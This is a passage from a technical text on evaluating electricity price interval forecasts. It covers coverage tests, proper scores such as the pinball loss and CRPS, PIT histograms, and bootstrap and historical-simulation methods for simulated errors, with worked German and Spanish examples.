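Christoffersen's test also compares each day only with the day before, so it may not detect misses that tend to recur on the same weekday. Dumitrescu and colleagues propose dividing the sequence into blocks and counting the misses in each. If misses are independent, the counts follow a binomial distribution, while clustering leaves some blocks with too many misses and others with too few. They tested forecasts of 5% value at risk calculated from the previous 250 simulated returns. With 1,500 test days and blocks of 100, their test rejected the forecasts 91% of the time, compared with 52% for Christoffersen's joint test.

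For day-ahead electricity prices, the independence test can compare each day's hit or miss with the previous day's, because today's price is already public when the forecaster issues tomorrow's interval. But an interval for the day after tomorrow is issued before tomorrow's price is known. One unexpected cold spell can then cause two misses in a row before the forecaster has seen either, so even ideal intervals can fail a test that compares consecutive days. A fair test of two-day-ahead intervals compares each day's result with the result two days earlier.

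### Why clustered misses matter for price risk

A windless spell or a jump in the gas price usually lasts more than a day. An interval that doesn't widen or move will miss repeatedly, and a retailer with unhedged evening purchases will take its losses close together. If misses in the example were independent, the probability of three in a row starting on a given day would be about 0.1%. With the observed 38.9% miss rate on the day after a miss, it is about 1.5%, fifteen times as high. A cash reserve that covers one bad evening a fortnight may not cover three in a week, even if the annual number of bad evenings is the same.

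Campbell makes the same argument about banks. A bank with four consecutive losses beyond its 1% value at risk may be managing risk worse than a bank with eight spread evenly over time, but under the capital rules he describes, only the second bank's capital requirement would have risen.

Forecasters can also use clusters of misses to improve the interval. If the miss rate is 39% on the day after a miss, the nominal 90% interval has only 61% coverage on those days, and the forecaster knows about the first miss in time to widen the next day's interval.

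### One test for each delivery hour

The auction sets all 24 of a day's hourly prices at once, and Weron and Maciejowska (2026) argue in *From electricity prices to profits* that these prices are better understood as separate products than as successive observations. Putting every hour into one long sequence turns 364 observations into 8,736, but it treats the hours of a day as successive. If the wind forecast is wrong for the whole evening, the intervals for 5, 6 and 7 p.m. may all miss together. The forecaster issued all the intervals before learning any of the prices, so missing together isn't a fault in them.

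Suppose the hits of any two hours on the same day have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of a day's total hits is then 1 + 23 × 0.3 = 7.9 times as large as if the hours were independent, and the 8,736 hours carry about as much information on average coverage as 1,106 independent ones. A Kupiec test that ignored this correlation would reject a perfectly calibrated 90% interval almost half the time. Christoffersen's test is also unsuitable for hourly sequences when volatility follows a repeating daily pattern, as it does in electricity prices. Clements and Taylor (2003) showed this problem with intraday stock index futures in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*.

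Researchers usually run a separate test for each delivery hour and report how many hours pass. Weron and Maciejowska use Kupiec's test for this. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) uses Christoffersen's and notes that most electricity studies overlook whether misses are independent.

When each hour of the day is tested separately at the 5% level, correct intervals will fail 1.2 of the 24 tests on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be 71%. In practice, failures tend to occur in neighbouring hours, so three failed evening hours may reflect one run of bad luck. With quarter-hourly prices, there are 96 tests and an average of 4.8 false failures.

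The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests and is valid even when the tests are dependent. For 24 hours, each test then has a level of 0.21% and a critical value of about 9.5. Over 364 days, an hour fails only if it has at least 56 misses, and the probability of detecting an hour whose true coverage is 87% drops from 42% to about 10%. The correction suits someone who wants to know whether any hour's coverage is wrong, but someone looking for hours to repair may prefer to run the uncorrected tests and then check the suspicious hours on new data.

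Pass counts from different studies are hard to compare, because a longer test period makes the test stricter. Rafał Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices*, tested each hour of Nord Pool prices over 26 weeks (182 days). With that many days, a 90% interval passes if its coverage is within about 4.4 percentage points of nominal. The hybrid Factor-QRA study has 778 test days for Polish day-ahead prices and 2,377 for German ones, so the tolerance falls to about 2.1 and 1.2 points. A 90% interval with 88.5% empirical coverage would pass the Polish test but fail the German one.

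Whether an hour passes also depends on the significance level. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) reports the number of hours that pass at both the 5% and the 1% level. The 1% test is easier to pass because it accepts up to 51 misses over 364 days, while the 5% test accepts up to 48.

### Separate tails and several levels

A 90% interval should miss 5% of prices on each side, but the tests so far count misses on both sides together. Suppose that in a year 30 prices fall above the upper bound and 6 fall below the lower one. The total of 36 is close to the expected 36.4, but each bound should have about 18.2 misses. Testing the bounds separately gives Kupiec statistics of 6.8 for the upper and 11.5 for the lower, so both fail. The upper bound is too low for a buyer worried about high prices, and the lower bound is lower than it needs to be. A likely cause is applying a symmetric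 rule to skewed prices.

*A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) tests the tails separately by applying Kupiec's test to nine quantiles, from 0.025 to 0.975, for every dispatch period of the Australian market. It reports systematic under-coverage for all its models. Testing the tails separately requires more tests, and each has less power because it has fewer expected misses.

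One test can cover several nominal levels at once. Campbell describes Pearson's Q test, which sorts outcomes into bins and compares the number in each with the number expected. Take the earlier example of Laplace errors with intervals from the normal rule, where the 90% interval was right but the 50% and 99% intervals were wrong. A typical year would look like this:

| Position of the price | Expected days | Observed days |
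|---|---|---|
| Inside the 50% interval | 182.0 | 224 |
| Between the 50% and 90% bounds | 145.6 | 105 |
| Between the 90% and 99% bounds | 32.8 | 26 |
| Outside the 99% interval | 3.6 | 9 |

Q is the squared difference between the observed and expected number of days in each bin, divided by the expected number and summed over the bins. Here it is 30.3, far above the 5% critical value of 7.81 for four bins. Kupiec's test on the 90% interval alone would give almost no evidence of miscalibration, since the 35 misses are very close to the expected 36.4.

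### Tests that use what the forecaster knew

A 90% interval has conditional coverage if its miss rate is 10% whatever the forecaster knew in advance. The test sets V(t) to 0.90 on a day with a miss and −0.10 on a day with a hit, so that V averages zero if coverage is correct. The interval lacks conditional coverage if V can be predicted, even partly, from variables known when the forecaster issued the interval, such as the weekday, the wind forecast or the previous miss.

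*Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts* (Taylor, 2021) uses a general form of this test from Nolde and Ziegel. Let h(t) be the list of chosen variables, m the average of V(t)h(t), and S the average of V(t)²h(t)h(t)ᵀ. The statistic n·mᵀS⁻¹m is then approximately chi-squared, with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables.

Suppose 60 of the 364 days were tight, with a forecast residual load above 30 GW, and 18 of the 36 misses fell on those days. The miss rate was 30% on tight days and 5.9% on the other 304. The test statistic sums (ΣV)²/ΣV² over the two groups. Tight days had 12 misses too many and contribute 12²/15.0 = 9.6. The others had 12.4 too few and contribute 12.4²/17.4 = 8.8. The total of 18.4 is well above the critical value of 5.99 for two variables. If the tight days were scattered through the year, neither Kupiec's nor Christoffersen's test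 would be likely to detect the problem.

A regression of misses can include many variables together. Dumitrescu and colleagues describe how Clements and Taylor used a logistic regression with indicators for the time of day to look for periodic patterns in misses. For electricity, forecast residual load is an obvious candidate because the spread of prices depends strongly on it. But trying twenty variables and reporting only the one for which the test fails is multiple testing, so the forecaster should choose the variables before looking at the results.

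Every variable used to test coverage must have been available at the time of the forecast. Actual wind output is unsuitable because even an ideal interval misses more often on days when the wind turned out far below its forecast. Selecting hours by their realised price causes the same problem.

### How to pass without forecasting anything

Suppose a forecaster chooses the prediction interval for 6 p.m. at random each morning. With 90% probability, it runs from −5,000 to 5,000 EUR/MWh, far beyond the legal price limits, so it is certain to contain the price. With 5% probability, it runs from 5,001 to 5,002, so the price is certain to be below it. With the remaining 5%, it runs from −5,002 to −5,001, so the price is certain to be above it.

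Randomly drawn intervals can contain no information about the price and still have an expected coverage of exactly 90%, with a 5% miss rate at each bound and misses that are independent of one another. Such intervals pass Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests as often as perfect intervals do. Because the draw is random, regressing the misses on the wind forecast doesn't expose them either. Taylor constructs strategic intervals of this kind to show that Christoffersen's test can be gamed for any price process.

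A less absurd version is harder to spot. A forecaster could toss a coin each day to choose between an 80% interval and one wide enough never to miss, and average coverage would again be 90%. A method whose interval widths vary erratically for reasons unrelated to price risk has the same effect, even if no one intends it.

Including the forecast itself among the variables fixes this. Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test, which Taylor builds on, does this for a single bound. It checks that misses have the right frequency and don't depend on the previous miss or the level of the bound. In the example, a lower bound of 5,001 is always followed by a miss, so the strategic forecast fails the test.

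Taylor extends the test to whole intervals. For each bound, he tests how often misses occur and whether they depend on the bound's own previous miss, the other bound's previous miss, or the bound's current level, which gives eight conditions. He says the test guards against the only strategic forecasts he can envisage, but that others may exist. A score that penalizes width, such as the interval score, also detects these forecasts, but Taylor notes that forecasts are sometimes judged on calibration alone.

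He applied the test to Nord Pool day-ahead prices from 2013 to 2018, with a separate model for each hour and 1,255 test days. All four of his methods produced a sample of possible log prices and converted it to prices. Two assumed constant error variance, and the other two used GARCH, a model in which the variance depends on recent errors. In each pair, one method simulated 10,000 values from an assumed error distribution, and the other built its sample from the model's past residuals. GARCH with past residuals had the best average coverage. Even so, Taylor's test rejected conditional calibration in many cases, for both the 80% and 95% intervals.

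A companion experiment with artificial data shows that average coverage can be misleading. Taylor generated 5,000 test observations from a known process with changing variance. At a nominal 80%, intervals that wrongly assumed constant variance covered 79.7% of them, while intervals from the true process covered 78.9%, so the wrong model looked better on average coverage. The conditional test rejected the wrong model (p-value 0.00) but not the true process (p-value 0.36).

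## Scores that weigh width against misses

Coverage tests can reject a bad interval, but they can't rank two intervals that both pass, because they ignore width. Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, compared 15 models on German day-ahead prices from December 2023 to November 2024. The crudest model used the price from the previous day or week as its forecast and added normally distributed errors. One version covered 90.4% of prices at a nominal 90%, closer than any other model, but its intervals averaged 121.8 EUR/MWh wide. A regression with conformal bounds, which come from held-out forecast errors, covered 91.4% with an average width of 52.8 EUR/MWh, and its intervals would be more useful for planning purchases. A score combines width and misses in one number, so that forecasts can be ranked.

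### Pinball loss

Pinball loss scores a single quantile forecast. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and a price y, it is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

A lower loss is better. If the forecast for the 0.95 quantile is 120 GBP/MWh, a price of 80 gives a loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2, while a price of 160 gives 0.95 × 40 = 38. A forecast that is too low is therefore penalised 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

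This ratio makes the true quantile the best forecast. Raising q by 1 GBP/MWh adds 0.05 to the loss when the price is below q and subtracts 0.95 when the price is above q. The two effects balance when 5% of prices are above q, which is the definition of the 0.95 quantile.

### The interval score

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, applies to a central interval from L to U with nominal coverage 1 − α. It is the width U − L, plus 2/α times the distance by which the price falls outside. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. If the interval is 20 to 120 and the price is 300, the score is

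100 + 20 × 180 = 3,700.

A price inside the interval would have scored 100. The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two bounds. Here the losses are 0.05 × 280 = 14 at the lower bound and 0.95 × 180 = 171 at the upper bound. Their sum is 185, and multiplying it by 2/α = 20 again gives 3,700.

One such spike adds as much to the annual total as 37 days without a miss. For the German peak of 994.19 EUR/MWh on 3 December 2026, an interval of 20 to 120 EUR/MWh would score about 17,600, as much as 176 days without a miss. This makes average scores from different years or markets hard to compare.

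When two forecasts are compared on the same prices, the height of the spike matters less. Suppose a rival forecast's interval is 20 to 150. At a price of 300, its score is 130 + 20 × 150 = 3,130, which is 570 better. At a price of 994 its advantage is still 570, because the extra distance adds the same penalty to both scores. A few spike days can still decide the ranking if one model's upper bound is well above the other's on those days.

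Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show why it isn't enough to pick the narrowest interval with correct coverage. They simulated a process whose variance depends on its latest value and issued 100,000 forecasts with each of three types of 95% interval:

| Interval | Empirical coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
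| True quantiles given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Quantiles of the whole history | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The interval with the smallest average width keeps that average low by shrinking to a single point when the variance is highest. At those times it misses, often by a lot, and the interval score reflects the size of those misses.

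In Taylor's artificial data, the model that wrongly assumed constant variance had better average coverage than the true process but a worse interval score. At a nominal coverage of 80%, it improved the score by 2.6% over a benchmark with normal errors, while the true process improved it by 8.3%.

### What makes a score proper

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. If S(P, y) is the penalty for forecasting P when the price turns out to be y, and Q is the true distribution, a proper score satisfies

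E[S(Q, Y)] ≤ E[S(P, Y)] for every P, where Y is drawn from Q.

The score is strictly proper if only Q achieves the minimum. A forecaster paid according to a proper score has no reason to misstate their forecast. The interval score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on two quantiles, and many distributions share the same two.

Some plausible scores are improper. Gneiting and Raftery compared several scores on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure. Each forecast was a normal distribution centred on the mean of five weather model runs, with a standard deviation r times that of the runs. The five runs were too close together, since the typical error of their mean was 1.55 times their typical spread. Four proper scores were best at values of r between 1.62 and 2.41, so they correctly favoured widening the distribution. The improper "linear score" equals the forecast density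 at the observed value. It was best at r = 0.05, so using it to choose r would have produced forecasts with almost no uncertainty.

The interval score is lowest for the central 90% interval, which leaves 5% of the probability on each side. When prices are skewed, the shortest interval containing 90% of the probability can be quite different, and according to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), no score is in general lowest for that interval.

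All proper scores rank the true distribution best in expectation, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) stress in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that these rankings can differ even with infinite data, so the choice of score should depend on the application. A retailer worried about high prices might use pinball loss at the 0.95 quantile, or a score weighted towards extremes.

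### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole predictive distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a price at or below x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least the realised price y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, describes the interval score as sampling the same idea at only two levels.

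The CRPS is in the same unit as the price, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. Researchers often approximate it with the average pinball loss at the 99 percentiles, and many leave out the factor of 2 needed to match the CRPS. Lebedev and colleagues leave it out, so their best published value of 4.66 corresponds to a CRPS of about 9.3 EUR/MWh.

Price spikes affect the CRPS less than they affect the interval score. Suppose the forecast is normal with a mean of 80 GBP/MWh and a standard deviation of 20. If the forecast is right, the expected CRPS is 11.3 and the expected score of the 90% interval is 82.5. A price of 300 gives a CRPS of 209, about 18 times its expected value, and an interval score of 3,808, about 46 times its expected value. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the realised price, is even more sensitive to spikes, because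 with a normal forecast it grows with the square of the distance between the price and the forecast mean.

### What a finite ensemble does to the CRPS

For an ensemble of n simulated prices x₁, …, xₙ, the formula is

CRPS = (1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2n²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the average distance from the simulated prices to the realised price. The second term, which is subtracted, is half the average distance between simulated prices. Without it, an ensemble bunched at one point could score better than one with the correct spread. Take simulated prices of 60, 80 and 130 and a realised price of 100. The first term is (40 + 20 + 30)/3 = 30. The distances between pairs are 20, 70 and 50, and each counts twice in the double sum, so the second term is 280/(2 × 3²) = 15.6. The CRPS is 30 − 15.6 = 14.4. With 10,000 simulated prices there are about 50 million pairs, but an equivalent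 formula using sorted prices avoids comparing them all.

The double sum includes the distance from each simulated price to itself, which is always zero, so the second term is on average only (n − 1)/n of its correct value. This raises the expected CRPS of even a perfect forecast by a factor of 1 + 1/n, an increase of 10% with 10 draws and 0.1% with 1,000. Comparing a model that has 50 paths with one that has 5,000 can therefore be unfair.

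Roberts (2026) points out in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* that scoring a small ensemble with the CRPS also favours overconfidence. If prices are normal and the ensemble consists of 10 independent normal draws, the expected CRPS is lowest when the standard deviation of the draws is about 17% too small. A 90% interval from that narrower distribution would cover only about 82% of prices. With 100 draws, the best standard deviation is only 2% too small.

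Replacing 2n² by 2n(n − 1) in the formula removes the bias. In the example, the second term becomes 280/12 = 23.3 and the score falls to 6.7. But this adjusted CRPS requires independent draws from the same distribution. Roberts shows that if a correction makes the draws dependent, for instance by shifting them all according to the ensemble's mean, minimising the adjusted score can make the ensemble too wide. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a global weather model, uses the unadjusted formula for this reason and reports little difference for ensembles of about 50. For price simulations with thousands of paths, the two formulas give nearly the same score.

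### Histograms that show what is wrong

A score of 14.4 doesn't show whether the forecast was too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set out a diagnostic approach based on maximising sharpness subject to calibration. A common diagnostic is the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), the forecast probability of a price at or below the one that occurred. For an ensemble, it is roughly the share of simulated prices below the realised price. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each bin of a ten-bin histogram should contain about 10% of them.

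The following shares assume that both the prices and the forecasts are normal:

| Forecast | Lowest bin | Average of the two middle bins | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Standard deviation 30% too small | 18.5% | 7.0% | 18.5% |
| Standard deviation 40% too large | 3.6% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| Mean half a standard deviation too low | 3.7% | 8.8% | 21.7% |

A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump means they are too wide. If the bars rise to the right, the forecasts are too low. With 364 days, the share in each bin has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so small bumps can easily arise by chance. Because F jumps at a legal price floor, the PIT value for a price exactly at the floor is usually drawn at random between the value of F just below the floor and its value at the floor.

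Poor forecasts can still produce a flat histogram. If the forecast standard deviation is 30% too small on half the days and 40% too large on the other half, each bin contains between 8.8% and 11.1% of the values, which is hard to distinguish from a flat histogram with one year of data. The 90% intervals, however, cover 75% of prices on the first half of the days and 98% on the second. Separate histograms for windy and still days would reveal the problem if these errors in the standard deviation depend on the wind forecast. Using the distribution of last year's prices as the forecast can also give a flat histogram, although it contains no information specific to tomorrow.

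A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against forecast probabilities. For intervals, it shows empirical coverage at each nominal level, and perfect calibration is a diagonal line. These are some of the points for the German forecasts of Lebedev and colleagues:

| Nominal coverage | Naive model | Neural network | Regression with QRA | Regression with conformal bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
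| 50% | 63.6% | 44.2% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| 70% | 77.9% | 62.3% | 65.6% | 72.2% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| 98% | 97.3% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 98.2% |

The neural network outputs a normal distribution, and its line is below the diagonal throughout, so its intervals are too narrow. QRA, quantile regression averaging, uses several point forecasts as inputs to a quantile regression. The naive model's line starts well above the diagonal and crosses it just after 90%. Normal intervals produce the same pattern when errors have heavy tails. The naive model's coverage at 90% is excellent largely because its line happens to cross the diagonal near that level.

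Because interval coverage counts misses on both sides together, a diagram of individual quantiles is more informative.

### Do proper scores neglect calibration?

Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) conclude in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* that proper scores often favour sharpness over calibration. They forecast the next 24 hourly day-ahead prices in European markets from the previous 168 hours. A neural network made repeated point forecasts with random parts of the network switched off, and a final stage turned these and calendar variables into quantiles.

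They trained the final stage either with pinball loss or with a loss that Chung and colleagues designed for calibration. The Chung loss shifts quantiles up or down when their coverage is wrong and includes a term that discourages excessive width. Lettner and colleagues also trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one, with three other losses:

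| Model | Training loss | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile model | Pinball | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Quantile model | Chung | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Quantile model | Chung, grouped by weekday and hour | 21.74 | 0.274 |
| Normalizing flow | Logarithmic score | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalizing flow | CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalizing flow | Energy score | 25.08 | 0.156 |

These numbers don't support the conclusion. Training with pinball loss, a proper score, gave less than half the calibration error of the loss designed for calibration. All three losses for the normalizing flow are also proper scores (the energy score extends the CRPS to whole price paths), and the one with the best CRPS also had the lowest calibration error. The flow results show that the choice of proper score matters, but not that proper scores in general lead to poor calibration.

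The quantile results are also weak evidence about the Chung loss, because the model changed along with the loss. For the final stage, Lettner and colleagues used pinball loss to train a separate linear regression for every hour and quantile, but used the Chung loss to train a neural network with two hidden layers for each hour. They also fixed the balance between calibration and sharpness at 0.5, whereas Chung and colleagues had tuned it. A fair test would train the same final stage with both losses.

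The forecasts were still poorly calibrated. The paper doesn't define its calibration error, but if it is the usual average gap between nominal and observed frequencies, even the best value, 0.107, is a gap of about 11 percentage points. PIT histograms for both types of model also showed bias or overconfidence. Pinball loss may not be the cause, because minimising it in a linear quantile regression with an intercept puts about 95% of the training prices below the fitted 0.95 quantile. Poor coverage on later data would then come from overfitting or a change in the market, which a different training loss would not necessarily fix.

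There is a better argument for their concern. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition of any expected proper score:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is how hard the prices are to predict from their overall distribution alone. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that distribution if they were recalibrated. Miscalibration always makes the score worse, but a model with enough discrimination can still beat a better calibrated one.

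The same can happen within one model. In the sea-level pressure data of Gneiting and Raftery, 90% intervals reached their nominal coverage at r = 2.11, but their interval score was best at r = 1.72, where coverage was below 90%. Changing r moves the bounds furthest on days when the weather model runs are far apart, so those days have the most influence on the best r. At the best r, the miss rate is 10% if each day is weighted by its spread, and the many misses on days with very little spread hardly count. A forecaster who selects a model by its score should therefore check calibration separately.

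### Is the difference in scores real?

The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether one model's advantage could be due to chance. For each day, the forecaster subtracts one model's score from the other's, then divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between days. If the models are equally good, the result is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For day-ahead prices, it makes sense to average each day's 24 hourly scores first, because errors within a day are correlated.

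Suppose we compare the same two intervals, 20 to 120 and 20 to 150, over 364 days. The price is above 150 on 25 days and between 20 and 120 on the rest. The wider interval scores 30 worse on 339 days and 570 better on 25, so it is better by 11.2 a day on average. But if the days are independent, the standard error of that average is 8.0, which gives a test statistic of only 1.4. When the advantage depends on a few spike days, a year of data may be too short to confirm it.

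Lebedev and colleagues applied the test to the CRPS of ten of their models. The regressions with QRA, conformal bounds and a changing-variance model had scores of 4.670, 4.666 and 4.662, which did not differ significantly. All three were significantly better than the neural networks and the naive model. Lebedev and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing, and with 45 pairs of models, about two pairs would appear significantly different at the 5% level even if all ten models were equally good.

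## Where the simulated errors come from

A simulation needs a random error for every simulated price. The forecaster can draw it from an assumed distribution, from the model's residuals on the data used to fit it, or from the errors of forecasts for prices outside that data.

### Normal draws and resampled residuals

The simplest way to simulate errors is to draw them from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the standard deviation of past errors. Electricity prices have heavy tails, so this distribution fits them poorly, and the result also depends on which past errors the forecaster uses. Lebedev and colleagues' naive model used errors from the 12 months before the test year, and its 90% intervals were 121.8 EUR/MWh wide and covered 90.4% of prices. With errors from October 2018 to November 2022, which include the energy crisis, the intervals were 139.3 EUR/MWh wide and covered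 93.9%.

Resampling past residuals avoids the normal assumption. Wu and Politis give these steps:

1. Fit the model to the latest T days.
2. Subtract the fitted price from the actual price on each day. The differences are the in-sample residuals.
3. Subtract the average residual from each of them, so that they average zero.
4. Draw residuals at random, with replacement, and use them as the errors in the simulation.

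A residual bootstrap draws the simulated errors at random from the model's residuals. If the residuals are skewed or heavy-tailed, the simulated errors will be too. For prices one step ahead, the forecaster can skip the random draw and add each residual to the point forecast once, so 364 days of data give 364 simulated prices. But no simulated error can be larger than the largest residual, and simulating larger errors requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

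### Why in-sample residuals are too small

Least-squares fitting makes the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, so the coefficients partly adapt to the random errors in the fitted prices. Suppose the price depends linearly on k inputs, the true errors are independent with variance σ², and the forecaster estimates k coefficients from T days. The residuals then have an average variance of

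σ²(1 − k/T).

With as many coefficients as days, the model would reproduce every price and all residuals would be zero.

A real forecast error has a variance above σ², because the estimated coefficients are slightly wrong. Zhang and Politis (2021), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, give this variance as

σ²(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x),

where X contains the inputs for the T days, one row per day, and x contains tomorrow's inputs. If tomorrow is a typical day and k is small compared with T, the extra term is about k/T. The standard deviation of the residuals is therefore too small by a factor of about √((1 − k/T)/(1 + k/T)).

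The price model of Weron and Maciejowska has 17 coefficients for each hour. Seven are for the days of the week, four for earlier prices at the same hour, two for the previous day's lowest and highest price, and one each for forecast demand, forecast renewable output, the coal price and the gas price. With 364 days of data, k/T is 0.047 and the residuals are about 4.6% too small. If the errors are normal, a 95% interval covers 93.9% of prices. With only 42 days of data, coverage would fall below 80%. A neural network large enough to reproduce its training prices can have residuals close to zero, and intervals based on them would be too narrow to be useful.

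### Leaving out the day being predicted

One remedy is to leave out each day t in turn, fit the model to the other T − 1 days, predict day t and record the error. Wu and Politis call these errors predictive residuals, also known as leave-one-out residuals.

Leave-one-out residuals in a linear regression can be calculated without refitting the model. Each one equals e/(1 − h), where e is the ordinary residual and h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x measures how unusual that day's inputs, x, are. The average of h over all T days is k/T. On a typical day in the 17-coefficient model, a residual of 20 EUR/MWh becomes 21. On a day with extreme wind and demand forecasts and an h of 0.3, a residual of 70 becomes 100. The variance of a leave-one-out residual is σ²/(1 − h). On a typical day this is approximately σ²(1 + k/T), which matches the variance of a real forecast error.

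The leave-one-out correction deals only with estimated coefficients. Each fit uses days both before and after day t. If gas prices jump in March, a model fitted to the whole year except 10 March already reflects the new price level, which a forecaster on 9 March might not have had in the data. Leave-one-out residuals are therefore still too small when the market is changing.

### Historical simulation and repeated random splits

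Historical simulation uses the errors of forecasts made in the right order. Weron and Maciejowska carry it out with 364 days of data:

1. Set aside the latest 182 days.
2. Fit the model to the 182 days before the first of these, forecast that first day and record the error.
3. Move the fitting window forward by one day and repeat, until all 182 days have an error.
4. Fit the model to the latest 182 days and forecast tomorrow's price.
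5. Add each of the 182 errors to this forecast.

The errors include the effects of estimating the coefficients and of market changes between fitting and forecasting. Conformal prediction uses held-out errors in much the same way. Lebedev and colleagues use "historical simulation" for a different method, which fits a normal distribution to past errors.

The disadvantage is that each fit uses only half the data. This raises the standard deviation of the forecast error by only about 2% for the regression with 17 coefficients, but the increase would be much larger for a model with 150 inputs. The bounds are also noisy, since only four or five of the 182 errors are beyond each bound of a 95% interval.

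Maciejowska and Nitka proposed another method in 2026, which they call multiple split:

1. Divide the 364 days at random into two halves.
2. Fit the model to one half, predict the days in the other half and record the 182 errors.
3. Forecast tomorrow's price with the same fitted model and add the 182 errors.
4. Repeat with N different random splits and pool the 182 × N simulated prices.

All 364 days now contribute errors, and the bounds depend less on a few of them. However, as with leave-one-out residuals, the models are fitted partly on days after the ones they predict.

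The method also slightly exaggerates the uncertainty in the coefficients. Each error includes the effect of estimating the coefficients from only half the data, and pooling the simulated prices adds further variation because every split gives a different point forecast. For the regression above, a rough calculation puts the variance of the simulated prices at σ²(1 + 3k/T), when σ²(1 + k/T) would be enough. A nominal 95% interval would then cover about 95.9% of prices.

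### Three years of German and Spanish prices

Weron and Maciejowska compared these methods on day-ahead prices in Germany and Spain. They used one year of data for each forecast. They tested nominal 95% intervals from 2022 to 2024, applying Kupiec's coverage test to each hour of the day. They also included a quantile regression, which models each quantile as a linear function of the point forecast.

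Three of the methods have a second version that averages over four fitting windows. For historical simulation and quantile regression, the windows are 42, 56, 178 and 182 days. For repeated splits, the four samples are the latest 84, 112, 357 and 364 days, and the errors in each split come from 42 days drawn at random from the latest 84. The forecaster averages the four forecasts and the four errors for each held-out day.

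| Method | Coverage, Germany | Hours passing (of 24) | CRPS | Coverage, Spain | Hours passing (of 24) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample errors | 92.64% | 2 | 18.67 | 93.28% | 6 | 12.85 |
| Historical simulation | 94.45% | 23 | 17.80 | 94.92% | 24 | 12.93 |
| Repeated splits | 95.43% | 22 | 18.31 | 95.51% | 22 | 12.71 |
| Quantile regression | 93.43% | 11 | 17.22 | 93.52% | 9 | 12.84 |
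| Historical simulation, averaged | 94.44% | 22 | 16.74 | 94.74% | 24 | 12.18 |
| Repeated splits, averaged | 94.29% | 22 | 16.42 | 94.18% | 18 | 12.02 |
| Quantile regression, averaged | 93.55% | 11 | 16.23 | 93.79% | 13 | 12.05 |

In Germany, intervals from in-sample errors passed Kupiec's test in 8.3% of hours, compared with 95.8% for historical simulation and 91.7% for repeated splits. These pass rates exaggerate the differences in coverage. Over 1,096 test days, an hour of the day passes at the 5% level if its coverage is between about 93.7% and 96.2%. Average coverage was about one percentage point below that range for the in-sample intervals and just inside it for historical simulation.

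For in-sample errors from a regression with 17 coefficients, the formula predicted a coverage of 93.9%, which explains about half of the German shortfall and two-thirds of the Spanish one. Market changes probably explain much of the rest, since the test began in 2022, when the energy crisis made the previous year's errors a poor guide. Historical simulation did better even though it used only 182 errors. Even under ideal conditions, an interval from the fifth smallest to the fifth largest of 182 errors has an expected coverage of 94.5%, almost exactly the German result.

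The CRPS ranks the methods differently from coverage. In Spain, in-sample errors scored slightly better than historical simulation despite much worse coverage, probably because the point forecasts used twice as many days of data. In Germany, historical simulation had a CRPS of 17.80, better than the 18.31 for repeated splits, although Weron and Maciejowska write that repeated splits did better. The forecasts for historical simulation came from the latest 182 days, which may have been an advantage when prices were changing quickly. Averaging over windows improved every method's CRPS by 5.4% to 10.3%, most for repeated splits in Germany, but did not consistently bring coverage closer to 95%. Much of the difference in CRPS therefore seems to come from the point forecasts and not from the errors added to them.

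Weron and Maciejowska recommend the averaged version of repeated splits. It had the best CRPS in Spain and the second best in Germany, and the best score in both countries on a version of the CRPS restricted to the lowest and highest tenth of the quantiles. They also write in their abstract that its coverage is generally better than that of the other methods, but the coverage of plain historical simulation was closer to 95% in both countries.

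### From price errors to battery profits

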